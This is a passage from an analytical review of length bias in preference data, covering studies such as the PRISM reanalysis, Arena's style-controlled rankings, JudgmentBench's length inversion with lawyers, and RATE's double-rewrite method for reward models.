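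Comparing two responses from the same generator also removes this problem, because the model's coding ability, for example, is the same for both. But the responses can still differ in quality.

Using a single generator also changes what raters compare. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared PRISM with Community Alignment, whose raters had the same instructions. In Community Alignment, one model wrote all four candidate answers to a prompt after being asked for diverse values. PRISM's answers differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the prompt, while Community Alignment's differed in the advice and values they contained. If the association between length and preference shrinks in pairs from one generator, that may be because those pairs seldom include both a refusal and a full answer.

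Another control is to keep only the pairs whose two responses are nearly equal in length. If one model still wins more often in these pairs, the difference in length cannot be the reason. But matching can select unusual answers. For example, a wordy model's ordinary answers might beat a terse rival's 70% of the time at any length, while its refusals win 10% of the time. Suppose refusals make up only 2% of its answers, but a quarter of the answers short enough to match the rival's. The wordy model then wins 68.8% of all pairs and 55% of the matched ones. An analyst might wrongly attribute most of its lead to length, which has no effect in this example. Matching also removes the variation in length needed to measure the effect of length.

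The analyst can instead add a measure of quality to a regression, but a noisy measure removes only part of the link between length and quality, as the formula from Pei, Pischke and Schwandt shows.

### Length in the PRISM ratings

Chen and colleagues combine several of these controls in their reanalysis of PRISM, which covers 29,347 responses in 7,978 conversations with 1,396 participants. They leave out 670 responses of fewer than three words, mostly one-word outputs from a single model. Their regression is

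rating = conversation + generator + position on the screen + (weight × feature, summed over 12 features) + error

A program computes the 12 features from the text of each response. The length feature is the logarithm of the word count, so going from 50 to 100 words counts as much as going from 100 to 200. Chen and colleagues subtract the conversation's average from each feature and divide by the standard deviation of the results. A weight is therefore the change in rating points associated with an increase of one standard deviation in the feature, with the other features, the conversation, the generator and the position held fixed.

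Length had the largest weight, 5.56 points, with a standard error of 0.31. Relevance to the prompt came next at 3.69, and refusals or disclaimers such as "as an AI" had a weight of −2.14. Ratings within a conversation typically spanned 52 points, so a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a rating increase of about a tenth of that span.

Generator and position alone accounted for 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all 12 features raised this to 25.6%. So which model wrote the response mattered more than anything the program measured in the text, though part of the 19.5% may reflect consistent differences between the models in those features, including length.

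The weight on length also depended on the request. It was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in ones where participants could ask about anything, and it rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length. This could be because people want fuller answers to complicated questions, or because they find complicated answers harder to check and rely on length instead.

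The regression controls for quality only weakly. Seven of the features were meant as proxies for qualities whose importance participants had rated. The proxy for factuality counts numbers and capitalised words per hundred words, and it had almost no association (0.01) with how factual and informative participants thought their chosen response was. Length had the strongest association with that rating of all 12 features, at 0.09. Longer responses may have contained more facts or only seemed to. We cannot tell which from participants' impressions, just as we could not from the HelpSteer raters' scores.

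PRISM's answers are also short by current standards. The median is 57 words, compared with an average of 364 for the GPT-4 answers that Hu and colleagues used. A length limit cut off 12.9% of the responses mid-sentence. As with HelpSteer's short answers, good raters would probably give some credit for length, and the weight on length may not carry over to 800-word answers.

### Two samples from the same model

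In later turns of the conversations, participants rated two samples from the same model, and the weight on length was 1.84 points, with a standard error of 0.16. This is about two thirds lower than the original 5.56, but the other features that Chen and colleagues report give a reason for caution about attributing the drop to differences between generators.

| Feature | Weight, first turn | Weight, later turns | Later weight as a share of the first |
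|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 | 1.84 | 33% |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.69 | 1.12 | 30% |
| Coherence | 1.58 | 0.83 | 53% |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | −2.14 | −0.81 | 38% |

All four weights shrank, so whatever caused the drop did not affect length alone. One possible cause is a change in the unit of measurement. Chen and colleagues plot both sets of weights on one axis, but they do not state whether the later weights use the first-turn standard deviations or new ones. Two samples from one model probably differ less in length than answers from different models do, so this choice probably affects the size of the length weight.

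If the standard deviation of log length in the first turn is 0.5, a response one standard deviation longer than another has about 65% more words, and a weight of 5.56 means that doubling the length goes with 7.7 more points. If the later weight of 1.84 is for the same standard deviation, doubling the length in later turns goes with only 2.6 more points. If the standard deviation in later turns is 0.165, doubling the length still goes with 7.7 more points. The association with length would then not have weakened, and the weight would be smaller because the samples were more alike in length.

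If the unit is the same, the drop is consistent with models being better on some prompts than on others and writing more on those. Comparing answers from the same model would account for this, while a fixed effect for the generator would not. However, the later turns also differed in other ways. Participants compared two answers instead of up to four, and a conversation was already under way. People may also rate two similar answers closer together, which would shrink every weight.

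The association with length remains in later turns, where one model wrote both responses, and at 1.84 points it is more than 11 times its standard error. This doesn't show that length causes the remaining 1.84 points, let alone that raters are biased towards length.

Chen and colleagues also used the weights from the first turn to predict which of two samples from one model a participant would prefer. This test avoids some of the trouble with units because it depends on the weights' relative sizes. The predictions were right for 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A similar model that also took into account which generator wrote each answer ranked 65.8% of first-turn pairs correctly. Length and the other features therefore help only a little in predicting people's choices between samples from one model.

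### Participants who asked for shorter answers

PRISM's participants also wrote comments after each conversation, and Chen and colleagues used word-matching rules to find requests about length in these comments. The rules detected a request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer ones from 24%. These are probably underestimates, since a comparison with an independent reader suggests that the rules found only about a fifth of such requests. About three quarters of the matches were genuine requests.

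For each conversation, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the participant's other conversations that included requests for shorter answers, minus the share that included requests for longer ones. The weight on length was 0.78 points lower for each standard deviation increase in this difference, or about one more request for brevity in eight conversations. The link held when they counted only requests from earlier conversations, which the conversation's ratings could not have prompted.

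This suggests that part of the weight people give to length reflects their taste in length. People who want short answers ask for them and then give length less credit, as one would expect of a considered preference. The evidence is weaker for the many participants who never mentioned length. It is also unclear why participants' requests about length had no detectable link with the weight they had given it in the same conversation (−0.39 points, p = 0.54). Perhaps people complain about length mostly when the answer they liked best was too long.

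Participants differed in how much weight they gave to length. When Chen and colleagues put everyone's ratings on a common scale, the weight on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants favoured shorter answers, other things being equal. Adjusting for prompt length and conversation type barely changed the spread, so it does not seem to come from some people habitually asking longer questions.

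A correction that subtracts the same amount per word for every rater would therefore be wrong for many of them. Correcting each rater separately is not possible with this dataset, because participants had a median of only six conversations each, and a weight estimated from half of a person's conversations was almost unrelated to the weight from the other half (for length, the correlation was 0.018).

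### The same words read aloud

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) took 100 prompts from PRISM, with two answers each, and randomly assigned 94 Americans either to read the answers or to hear them in a synthetic voice. Listeners could not skip ahead the first time they heard an answer. Longer answers got higher ratings in both groups, but the slope was steeper for readers (4.92) than for listeners (3.52). Neither slope is comparable with the 5.56 found by Chen and colleagues, who measured length differently.

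The regression does not include the generator, so both slopes may partly reflect better models writing more. But the words were identical in both groups, so if the gap between the slopes is real, it comes from how people take in an answer rather than from its content.

One prompt asked for an interesting fact about fishes. One answer gave three facts with some elaboration, and the other gave one. Readers rated the longer answer 82.2 and the shorter one 47.8. Listeners preferred the shorter answer, 90.7 to 58.2. A listener complained that the longer answer gave three facts when the user asked for one, while a reader faulted the shorter answer for giving only one. Both views are reasonable. Readers may be too easily impressed by a full screen of text, or listeners may resent sitting through something they could have skimmed in writing, so the gap does not measure a bias in either group.

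The result is also fragile. The difference between the slopes only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and it varied a lot when Broukhim and colleagues repeated the audio test with other voices on 30 of the prompts.

| How people received the answers (same 30 prompts) | Length slope |
|---|---|
| Text | 5.32 |
| Original voice | 4.73 |
| Second voice from the same speech program | 1.83 |
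| Voice from Chatterbox | 6.68 |
| Voice from Qwen3-TTS | 2.99 |

Listeners to the Chatterbox voice, the most expressive of the four, rewarded length more than readers did. In another test, on a different set of 30 prompts, people heard the earlier conversation as well as the answers, and the slope of score against length was close to zero. It was 0.64 when one voice spoke the whole conversation (22 raters) and 1.29 when each speaker had a separate voice (23 raters). Both groups were small, and 10 raters in the first gave almost the same score to everything, which flattens any slope.

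### Rankings that adjust for length and formatting

Sites that rank models by visitors' votes use similar controls to separate what a model writes from how it presents it. LMSYS (2024), the group then behind Arena, added length to the Bradley-Terry rule as a variable with a score of its own, alongside the score of each model. It did the same for headings, bold text and lists. In terms of log-odds, the rule becomes

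log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + γ × (length of A − length of B) + similar terms for formatting

The models' scores, s_A and s_B, are meant to reflect their strength with the effect of length removed. Arena's *FAQ* still describes a Bradley-Terry ranking with extra features for style control. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source version of the site's ranking code, includes a style-controlled leaderboard as an example.

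Such an adjustment moves a model further in the ranking when scores are closer. A sample leaderboard in *Arena-Rank* has seven consecutive models with scores between 1,079.4 and 1,061.3. If the scores follow the usual chess scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, the top model of the seven would beat the bottom one only 52.6% of the time.

As an invented example, suppose γ is 0.05 for every hundred tokens and the top model of the seven writes 200 tokens more than each of the others. The extra tokens would raise a response's chance of winning from 50% to 52.5%, a difference that few voters would notice in themselves. Adjusting for it would lower the top model's score by 17 points and drop it to sixth of the seven. A big change in rank after style control is therefore compatible with voters caring very little about length.

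Each vote holds the prompt and the rater fixed, and the models' scores account for their average strength, so the regression estimates γ mostly from votes in which a model wrote more or less than it usually does. A model may write more than usual because it found a second bug in the user's program. If that happens often, γ includes some credit for finding bugs, and the adjustment removes points that the model earned.

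γ also depends on the other variables in the regression. Long answers tend to have more headings and lists, so once the regression includes formatting, γ reflects only the variation in length that formatting does not account for. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. Long answers can take longer to appear, so if people dislike waiting, a ranking that doesn't adjust for loading time would understate how much they like length itself.

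The French government's site also uses a Bradley-Terry ranking, but Termignon and colleagues describe no adjustment for length or style. They acknowledge that models may win votes with longer, more confident or more conversational answers that are no better in quality, and they consider this bias hard to separate from genuine preference. The unadjusted ranking gives models credit for both, and an adjustment would remove the credit for genuine preference along with the bias.

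### Other features that come with length

Arena's formatting variables cover only the features that its developers thought to count. Movva and colleagues let a program find the features. It converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracts one response's numbers from the other's, and learns 32 features that describe the differences, about four of which apply to any one pair. A language model then gives each feature a description, such as "refuses user's request". Movva and colleagues estimate how each feature relates to people's choices while holding the difference in word count constant:

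P(A chosen over B) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count)

On Arena, responses that refused the request won 31 percentage points less often at the same length, while responses with headings, lists or bold text won 19 points more often. In PRISM, responses that would not express an opinion on a controversial topic won 14 points less often.

These results matter for the chosen-longer rate because refusals tend to be short and formatted answers long. If an analyst counted only words, some of the dislike of refusals and preference for formatting would look like a preference for length. Conversely, Movva and colleagues note that without the control for word count, features that resemble length show up among the strongest preferences.

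Movva and colleagues test each feature separately alongside word count, so the 19 points for formatting may include the effects of whatever else formatted answers have in common, such as a clearer structure. They say they cannot be sure the features cause people's choices. They also remove prompts with objectively correct answers, such as those on mathematics and coding, because correctness may dominate people's choices there and their numerical representation of the text is unlikely to capture it. The regression does not control for correctness, the quality an analyst would most like to hold constant.

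Across the seven datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, all 32 features together achieved on average about 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. Something else in the responses therefore predicts people's choices, and if longer responses tend to have more of it, the coefficient on word count will include its effect.

### Longer samples can be better samples

Suppose someone asks one model twice what a child needs in order to fly abroad with only one parent. One sample lists a passport and travel insurance. The other lists both and adds a letter of consent from the parent who isn't travelling, which border officials sometimes ask to see. The prompt, rater and generator are the same, and the formatting may be too. A rater who ignores length would choose the longer sample because of the letter.

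Even when one model writes both responses, unbiased raters can tend to choose the longer one. If the longer response is better in 55% of pairs, and raters recognise the better one 80% of the time, they will choose the longer one in 53% of pairs. Scores in the first HelpSteer dataset, where one model wrote every answer, are weak evidence that longer answers are often more correct, but this comparison is across different prompts.

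Longer samples can also be worse. A model may become incoherent and repeat itself, or add a confident but false sentence. If such samples are common, raters who overvalue length will show a weaker association between length and rating than their bias would otherwise produce. The 1.84 points in PRISM could therefore overstate or understate the length effect. More careful analysis of the existing ratings will not show which without a good measure of each sample's quality.

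Another way to test raters for length bias is to change the responses and collect new ratings. Length inversion, for example, regenerates the worse response to make it the longer one.

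## What happens when length itself is changed

An analyst can control only for confounders that have been measured. Chen and colleagues controlled for a good deal in the PRISM ratings, but the remaining association with length could still come from a quality that none of their measures captured. Changing the length of randomly chosen answers avoids this problem. Suppose an experimenter takes 200 answers and tosses a coin for each, padding the answer if the coin lands heads. Answers from strong and weak generators will be split roughly evenly between the two groups, as will answers that are better in ways nobody has measured. If the padded answers then win more often than the unpadded ones against the same rivals, the padding is very probably the reason.

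That result would be about padding, though, and not about length in general, because anyone who lengthens an answer has to choose which words to add.

### Four ways to change the length

The two kettle answers can show how much the choice matters. The short one has 26 words and the long one has 70.

| Treatment | What happens to the kettle answer | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | The short answer gains the remarks about hard water and the worktop | 26 to 45 |
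| Added detail | The short answer gains the warning about the taste of vinegar | 26 to 44 |
| Compression | The long answer loses its padding, and then more | 70 to 51 or fewer |
| Word-count instruction | The generator writes a new answer of about 70 words | 26 to about 70 |

The padded and detailed answers differ in length by one word. Raters who choose the detailed answer over the original may want the warning. The padded answer gives raters almost nothing for the extra reading, so comparing it with the original comes closest to testing whether they are biased towards length.

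The effect of shortening a response depends on how much is cut. Removing the first 19 words loses nothing the reader needs, but an editor who wants fewer than 51 words has to write more densely or drop some advice. When a model is instructed to reach a word count, it chooses what to add, which might be the warning, the padding, or a mistake such as recommending bleach. Kim and colleagues give the example of asking "What is an apple?" and telling the model to answer in five words, which sets the length but can also change what the answer says.

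*When AI Gives Advice* (2025) had people judge replies to 25 online posts seeking advice. Popular Reddit comments averaged 113 words. When a language model expanded them without expert guidance, they averaged 317 words and were rated best overall. Versions edited with expert guidance stayed at about 120 words and were rated lowest. Length may have helped the expanded comments, but the language model also rewrote the advice, so the ratings can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

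### Making the worse output longer

*JudgmentBench* used a word-count instruction to create its length inversion, and its raters were people. The study tested how well lawyers recognise differences in the quality of legal work, such as an email advising a client on what it may do between signing a deal and closing it. For each of 30 tasks, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write excellent, good and intermediate outputs. The instructions for each level specified how much analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance to show. These assigned levels, rather than the raters' judgments, served as the quality standard.

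Deeper and more complete outputs need more words. The typical excellent output was 1.38 times as long as the good one and about twice as long as the intermediate one, and the better output was longer in 99.3% of pairs. Fifty-one lawyers made 1,530 comparisons and chose the better output in 66.9% of them.

To look for signs of a length effect, the researchers first sorted these comparisons into four equal groups by difference in word count.

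| Difference in length (words) | Better output's win rate |
|---|---|
| 3–337 | 64.0% |
| 337–595 | 67.1% |
| 596–961 | 70.7% |
| 962–3,171 | 65.7% |

The win rate did not rise reliably with the difference in length. Either length mattered little, or the lawyers responded to which output was longer but not to how much longer it was. The original pairs could not show which explanation was right, because the better output was hardly ever the shorter one.

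The researchers therefore created pairs in which it was. They kept each excellent output and had the same model write a new version of the worse one, with a target length of

T = 2 × (length of excellent output) − (length of worse output)

If the excellent output has 1,400 words and the intermediate one has 700, the target for the new intermediate output is 2,100. It goes from being 700 words shorter than the excellent output to 700 words longer. The model received the same quality instructions as before, and was also asked to write roughly the target number of words without mentioning this requirement.

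Models often miss length targets. The researchers accepted the first complete output that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent response. After a miss, they adjusted the requested length in proportion to the error, within limits. If the model wrote 1,800 words when asked for 2,100, they would next ask for 2,450 (2,100 × 2,100/1,800).

Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 pairs again, with the excellent output unchanged and the worse one regenerated. The two outputs appeared in random order.

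| Pair | Judgments | Excellent output's win rate before | Win rate after | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

The lawyers had chosen the excellent output 211 times out of 300, and now they chose it 131 times. If the regenerated outputs were still worse, a_L was about 70% for these lawyers and a_S about 44%. That gap is much larger than the 11.4 points that would explain all of the lean towards length in WebGPT's human labels if the longer response were better half the time.

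*JudgmentBench* does not describe a control in which the lawyers judged unchanged pairs again. People often change their minds on a second look, as the raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did. Random changes would be unlikely to lower the excellent outputs' win rate this much, but a control would show whether the lawyers judged differently the second time for another reason, such as remembering the excellent output.

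### How much of the drop belongs to length

The researchers split the result using a simple model. Before the inversion, the excellent output has an advantage from its length, L, and a remaining advantage, Q, which covers everything else. Afterwards, length counts against it by the same amount. In percentage points, the win rates are

before = 50 + Q + L

after = 50 + Q − L

L is therefore half of the drop, or 13.3 points (95% interval 5.7 to 20.5), and Q is 7.0 points (0.7 to 13.2). Under this model, excellent outputs would win 57% of comparisons against equally long rivals, and about 66% of their original advantage over chance is associated with length. The intervals account for differences between the 12 lawyers but not for the tendency of judgments about the same task to agree, so the real uncertainty may well be larger.

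The researchers state that this calculation does not separate a preference for length from a preference for substance. Longer outputs may contain more useful analysis, and regenerating an output to hit a word count may change its quality in other ways.

Extending the model shows how much this matters. Suppose that regenerating the worse output improved it enough to take g points off the excellent output's win rate, apart from any effect of length. The second equation becomes

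after = 50 + Q − g − L

and the length part is then

L = 13.3 − g/2

while Q rises to 7.0 + g/2.

| Improvement in the worse output (g) | Length part (L) | Excellent output's other advantage, before (Q) | The same advantage, after (Q − g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 18.3 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| 0 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| 14 | 6.3 | 14.0 | 0 |
| 26.7 | 0 | 20.3 | −6.3 |

If the improvement, g, is worth 10 points, length accounts for about 8.3 points. For length to account for none, g would have to be 26.7 points, which would make the regenerated output better than the excellent one. That seems unlikely, because the model was still instructed to produce good or intermediate work. If the excellent output is still at least as good as the regenerated one, g is at most 14 points and length accounts for at least 6.3.

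This lower limit is uncertain because it depends on the true figure, estimated at 43.7%, being below 50%. The margin of error would be nearly six points either way if the 300 judgments were independent, and it could be larger because the same 12 people made all of them. The interval for L also shifts down as g rises. It runs from 0.7 to 15.5 at g = 10 and includes zero at g = 12.

The regenerated outputs had plenty of room to improve, because an intermediate output typically had to triple in length and a good one had to grow by about three quarters. The drop was larger for the intermediate outputs, which would be expected whether the lawyers favoured length or the extra words contained useful analysis. But a model that has to stretch a 700-word analysis to 2,100 words may ramble, in which case g is negative and length accounts for more than 13.3 points. An expert who didn't favour length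 could estimate g by scoring the old and new versions of the worse outputs.

The same worry applies to the original quality levels. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience reviewed the method of producing them. The researchers also had GPT-5.4, an AI rater, compare outputs, and it preferred excellent to good in 69 of 100 comparisons and good to intermediate in 67. Since the better output was nearly always longer, an AI rater that favoured length would also have confirmed the levels.

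The lawyers worked quickly enough to give some reason to suspect a real length effect. In the original study, they spent a median of 1.92 minutes on a comparison. At 250 words a minute, a person would read about 480 words in that time, and in half of the pairs one output was longer than the other by more than that. Each lawyer saw the three outputs for a task in three different pairings, so they could reuse some of their reading, but many of them must have skimmed. The researchers acknowledge that the speed may partly reflect shortcuts such as favouring the longer output.

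### What a rewrite changes by accident

Regenerating an answer produces a new piece of writing. Asking a language model to make an existing answer longer and change nothing else keeps more of the original, but models change other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied these accidental changes and a way to cancel some of them. In its experiments, reward models rather than people judged all of the text.

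One of their tests uses a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They took reviews that did, added spelling mistakes to some words, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite each review to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling without being asked. In one example, the misspelt review scored −7.6 and the rewrite scored −5.6. Someone who compared the two would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, even though the spelling had also changed.

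Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite, so that the review started with a vowel again. The new version also had correct spelling and scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, which is the right answer. More generally, if the original has the feature, the estimate is

score(second rewrite) − score(first rewrite)

and if the original lacks it, the two terms swap places. Both texts have now been through the same editor, so the changes that the editor always makes appear on both sides.

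The method works the same way for length. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers to questions from a Reddit forum, with the scores one reward model gave each version. The table shows four of these answers. Each effect is the longer version's score minus the shorter version's.

| Topic | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect of length, original against first rewrite | Effect of length, first against second rewrite |
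|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls in shooting games | 0.117 (short) | 0.155 (long) | 0.147 (short) | +0.038 | +0.007 |
| Solid-state drives | 0.134 (short) | 0.174 (long) | 0.163 (short) | +0.040 | +0.010 |
| Baseball and cricket | 0.140 (long) | 0.133 (short) | 0.125 (long) | +0.008 | −0.007 |
| Bombing a hurricane | 0.135 (long) | 0.134 (short) | 0.140 (long) | +0.001 | +0.005 |

The original answer about shooting games is a casual post without capital letters. Its score jumps when GPT-4o makes it longer and barely falls when GPT-4o makes it shorter again, so most of the gain probably came from GPT-4o tidying the text. Over all eight answers, the average effect of length is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are too few for an estimate, but Reber and colleagues find something similar across several reward models. Simply comparing the long and short answers in a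 dataset gives much larger effects of length than the double rewrite. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

The method assumes that the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so that GPT-4o is as likely to fix a typo when lengthening an answer as when shortening it. It also assumes that these changes add the same amount to the score whether the answer is long or short. Spelling corrections probably meet both conditions well enough.

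The double rewrite cancels changes that GPT-4o makes both when lengthening and when shortening an answer, but not what it adds when lengthening and removes when shortening, which is most likely to be useful detail. For example, if GPT-4o lengthens the short kettle answer by adding the warning about the taste, then drops the warning when it shortens the answer again, the comparison still includes the value of the warning.

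Reber and colleagues also distinguish the effect of making short answers longer from that of making long answers shorter, and warn that the two can differ substantially. *JudgmentBench* uses a symmetric model, in which the two effects must be equal.

### Edits meant to keep the content fixed

Kim and colleagues try to hold the content fixed with more specific instructions. They had GPT-4o-mini lengthen or shorten responses by adding or removing filler sentences, redundant phrases and repeated statements, by paraphrasing or summarising, and by changing the format. In one of their examples, a sentence about a woman who was happy to see her dog is followed by another saying that meeting the dog was pleasant. The second sentence is padding, but some of the other edits can change more than length. Summarising can lose detail, and turning prose into bullet points changes the formatting, which may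 itself affect how people and reward models judge a response.

They use these edits to test whether a reward model's preference flips when length changes. Suppose the reward model prefers a 180-word response, A, to a 60-word response, B. The editing model writes versions of A at about B's length and versions of B at about A's length. The reward model then compares each edited A with the original B, and each edited B with the original A. If its preference reverses in more than half of these comparisons, Kim and colleagues classify the original preference as length-biased.

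Kim and colleagues found this for 23,651 of 49,861 pairs, or 47.4%. They had replaced the dataset's original labels with a reward model's preferences, so the figure isn't direct evidence about raters. It also doesn't describe preference pairs in general, because they had selected pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer.

Even for the reward model, 47.4% may be too high. A summary of A that leaves out an important step should lose to B, and that reversal would reflect quality. Each comparison also sets an edited text against an unedited one, so a lengthened version of B may beat A because GPT-4o-mini corrected its spelling. When two scores are close, any small edit can reverse which response scores higher. Kim and colleagues used an automatic classifier to check that the edits preserved the meaning, but it rejected only about 2,000 of 474,000 edited pairs, which may mean that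 the edits were very good or that the classifier was lenient.

Kim and colleagues also made pairs of the opposite kind, in which the content changes and the length stays about the same. For example, one technique replaces a statement about record temperatures with one about air pollution. The length match is loose, because they sort responses into five length groups and count all responses in a group as equally long. The middle group runs from 98 to 204 tokens, so one response in it can be twice as long as another.

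They then trained reward models on both kinds of pair. When shortening A had reversed the preference, they marked B as the better response, which assumes that B really was better. They tested the models on Arena pairs in which people had preferred a response at least two length groups shorter than its rival. The original reward model agreed with people in 24.9% of these pairs, and the retrained one in 49.3%. The retraining plainly reduced the model's reliance on length. But random guessing would match people's choices in 50% of these pairs, so the improvement does not show that the model learned to recognise what made the shorter answers better.

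### When people judged the lengthened answers

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence here on how raters respond to padding, because people and models judged the same edited pairs. GPT-4o answered 100 one-sentence English questions that visitors had asked on Arena. Following the double-rewrite procedure, it then made each answer longer with instructions to change nothing else, and made the longer version shorter with the same instructions. The two rewrites formed the pair.

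Three paid participants recruited through the research website Prolific judged each pair. They could call it a tie and had to explain their choice in writing. The majority chose the longer answer in 33.7% of pairs. On the same pairs, four reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time on average.

The raters in this experiment mostly preferred the shorter answers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they mistook length for quality. The result also fits poorly with Kim and colleagues' claim that people often prefer longer responses with the same content. The reward models favoured longer answers more than people did, as Singhal and colleagues had found with WebGPT.

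The human result is uncertain because the sample was small and the raters often disagreed. Only 89 pairs had a clear majority, and 33.7% matches 30 of them, with a margin of error of about ten points either way. Bharadwaj and colleagues score a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so the average of 71.9% for length implies that only about 16% of the votes were unanimous. Three raters choosing at random between two responses would be unanimous 25% of the time. The option of calling a tie makes unanimity rarer, so the comparison isn't exact, but many of these choices must have been close.

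A majority vote also exaggerates a slight preference. If each rater independently chose the longer answer 39% of the time, and no rater declared a tie, the majority would choose it about 34% of the time.

Lengthening an answer could also change its content and style. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer says in 10 words that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long answer takes 41 words, adds that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day, and replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification through resistance training". It is more informative but much worse written. In a separate test of technical language, the human majority chose the version with more jargon in only 20.9% of pairs. If the longer answers tended to read like the one about exercise, some of the apparent dislike of length may have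 been dislike of jargon.

The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* moved towards the longer output, while the Prolific raters moved away from it, but the two groups made very different comparisons. The Prolific raters compared two versions of one short answer and could easily see that the longer one said nearly the same thing. The lawyers compared separate documents that could differ by thousands of words. Raters may well reject padding when they can recognise it but still favour length when they cannot read everything closely.

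The difference could also come from how the outputs were changed, since the regenerated legal outputs may have contained new analysis. A test would be to pad the intermediate legal outputs with repetition and standard phrases until they were longer than the excellent ones. If the lawyers' preference for the excellent outputs still collapsed, useful analysis could not be the reason. Hu and colleagues did something similar when they tripled an answer's length without adding information, but their rater was GPT-4.

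## When choosing the longer response is a mistake

If someone ran the missing test on the lawyers and found that they preferred documents made longer only by repetition and stock phrases, that would prove a length effect but not that the lawyers chose wrongly. A choice is wrong only by some standard, and the appropriate standard depends on what the preference data is used for.

Whether choosing the longer kettle answer is a mistake depends on the standard. Someone who checks only whether the method removes limescale will accept both answers, so by that standard neither choice is a mistake. An appliance technician might insist on the warning about the taste of vinegar and consider the short answer worse. The long answer would also be better under rating guidelines that put completeness above brevity, but not under guidelines that ask for the shortest answer that works. A rater who picked the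 long answer might reread it, notice the sentence about the worktop and wish they had picked the short one.

| Standard | A choice is a mistake if | Suits data for |
|---|---|---|
| A verifiable answer | the chosen response is wrong and the rejected one is right | teaching facts, mathematics or code |
| Expert adjudication | qualified people who took no part in the rating find the rejected response better | fields where users cannot judge the answer, such as medicine |
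| The written guidelines | the choice breaks the publisher's rules | training a model to follow those rules, and checking raters' work |
| The rater's own later judgment | the rater would reverse the choice after a careful reading | matching an assistant to what its users want |

No experiment can settle which standard is the true one. *JudgmentBench* points out that each way of scoring quality is itself a definition of quality, so it can't be used to choose between competing definitions.

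### Answers that someone can check

Questions with verifiable answers give the firmest standard for identifying a mistake because correctness doesn't depend on taste. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), language models answered questions with known answers and then explained their answers. Participants read each explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. In one experiment with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanation but kept the answer the same. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. People already overestimated the models' accuracy when they read ordinary explanations, so the added confidence was misplaced.

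Those participants judged one answer at a time. The study in Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2023) is closer to a preference dataset because its raters compared answers. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in about 100 or 50 words. Some answers were correct, and others contained about three major errors, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress. The researchers checked the answers and edited those that did not follow instructions. Then 377 crowd workers compared the versions, and 20 people with at least a master's degree, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200 comparisons.

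Wu and Aji report the results as ratings on the chess scale. Converting the ratings into expected win rates, with a tie as half a win, gives these figures for a correct answer against one with major errors:

| Lengths | Crowd workers favour the correct answer | Experts favour the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer longer | 71% | 87% |
| Both about 100 words | 59% | 83% |
| Both about 50 words | 55% | 76% |
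| Correct answer shorter | 42% | 69% |

The top and bottom rows are rough estimates of a_L and a_S, which differ by 29 points for the crowd workers and 18 for the experts. Judged on factual accuracy, crowd workers who preferred a long answer full of errors to a short correct one were making a mistake. But in the middle rows, where the lengths were equal, they did little better than chance, which suggests that their main problem was failing to notice the errors.

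The gaps probably overstate the length bias. Three errors in 50 words are easier to spot than three errors in 100, so the pairs with a longer correct answer were also easier to judge. The short answers also gave less detail, which Wu and Aji note was one of the scoring criteria. The experts' figures rest on only 200 comparisons spread over 12 kinds of answer.

A verifiable answer says nothing about a pair in which both responses are right. Many everyday prompts have no answer to check at all.

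### Experts and written rules

Expert adjudication covers more prompts, but experts can also favour length. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, using essays by secondary-school students learning English. They chose 45 essays that professional raters had already scored, five for each combination of three scores and three lengths. Then 84 trainee teachers rated nine essays each. Any difference in the teachers' ratings between short and long essays with the same professional score looked like a bias.

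The teachers gave the short essays 3.11 points on average, the medium ones 2.78 and the long ones 2.70. The teachers may have undervalued length, or the professionals may have overvalued it. If the professionals add half a point to a long essay for its length alone, a long essay that they score 3 deserves 2.5, and a teacher who gives it 2.5 is right but seems biased against long essays.

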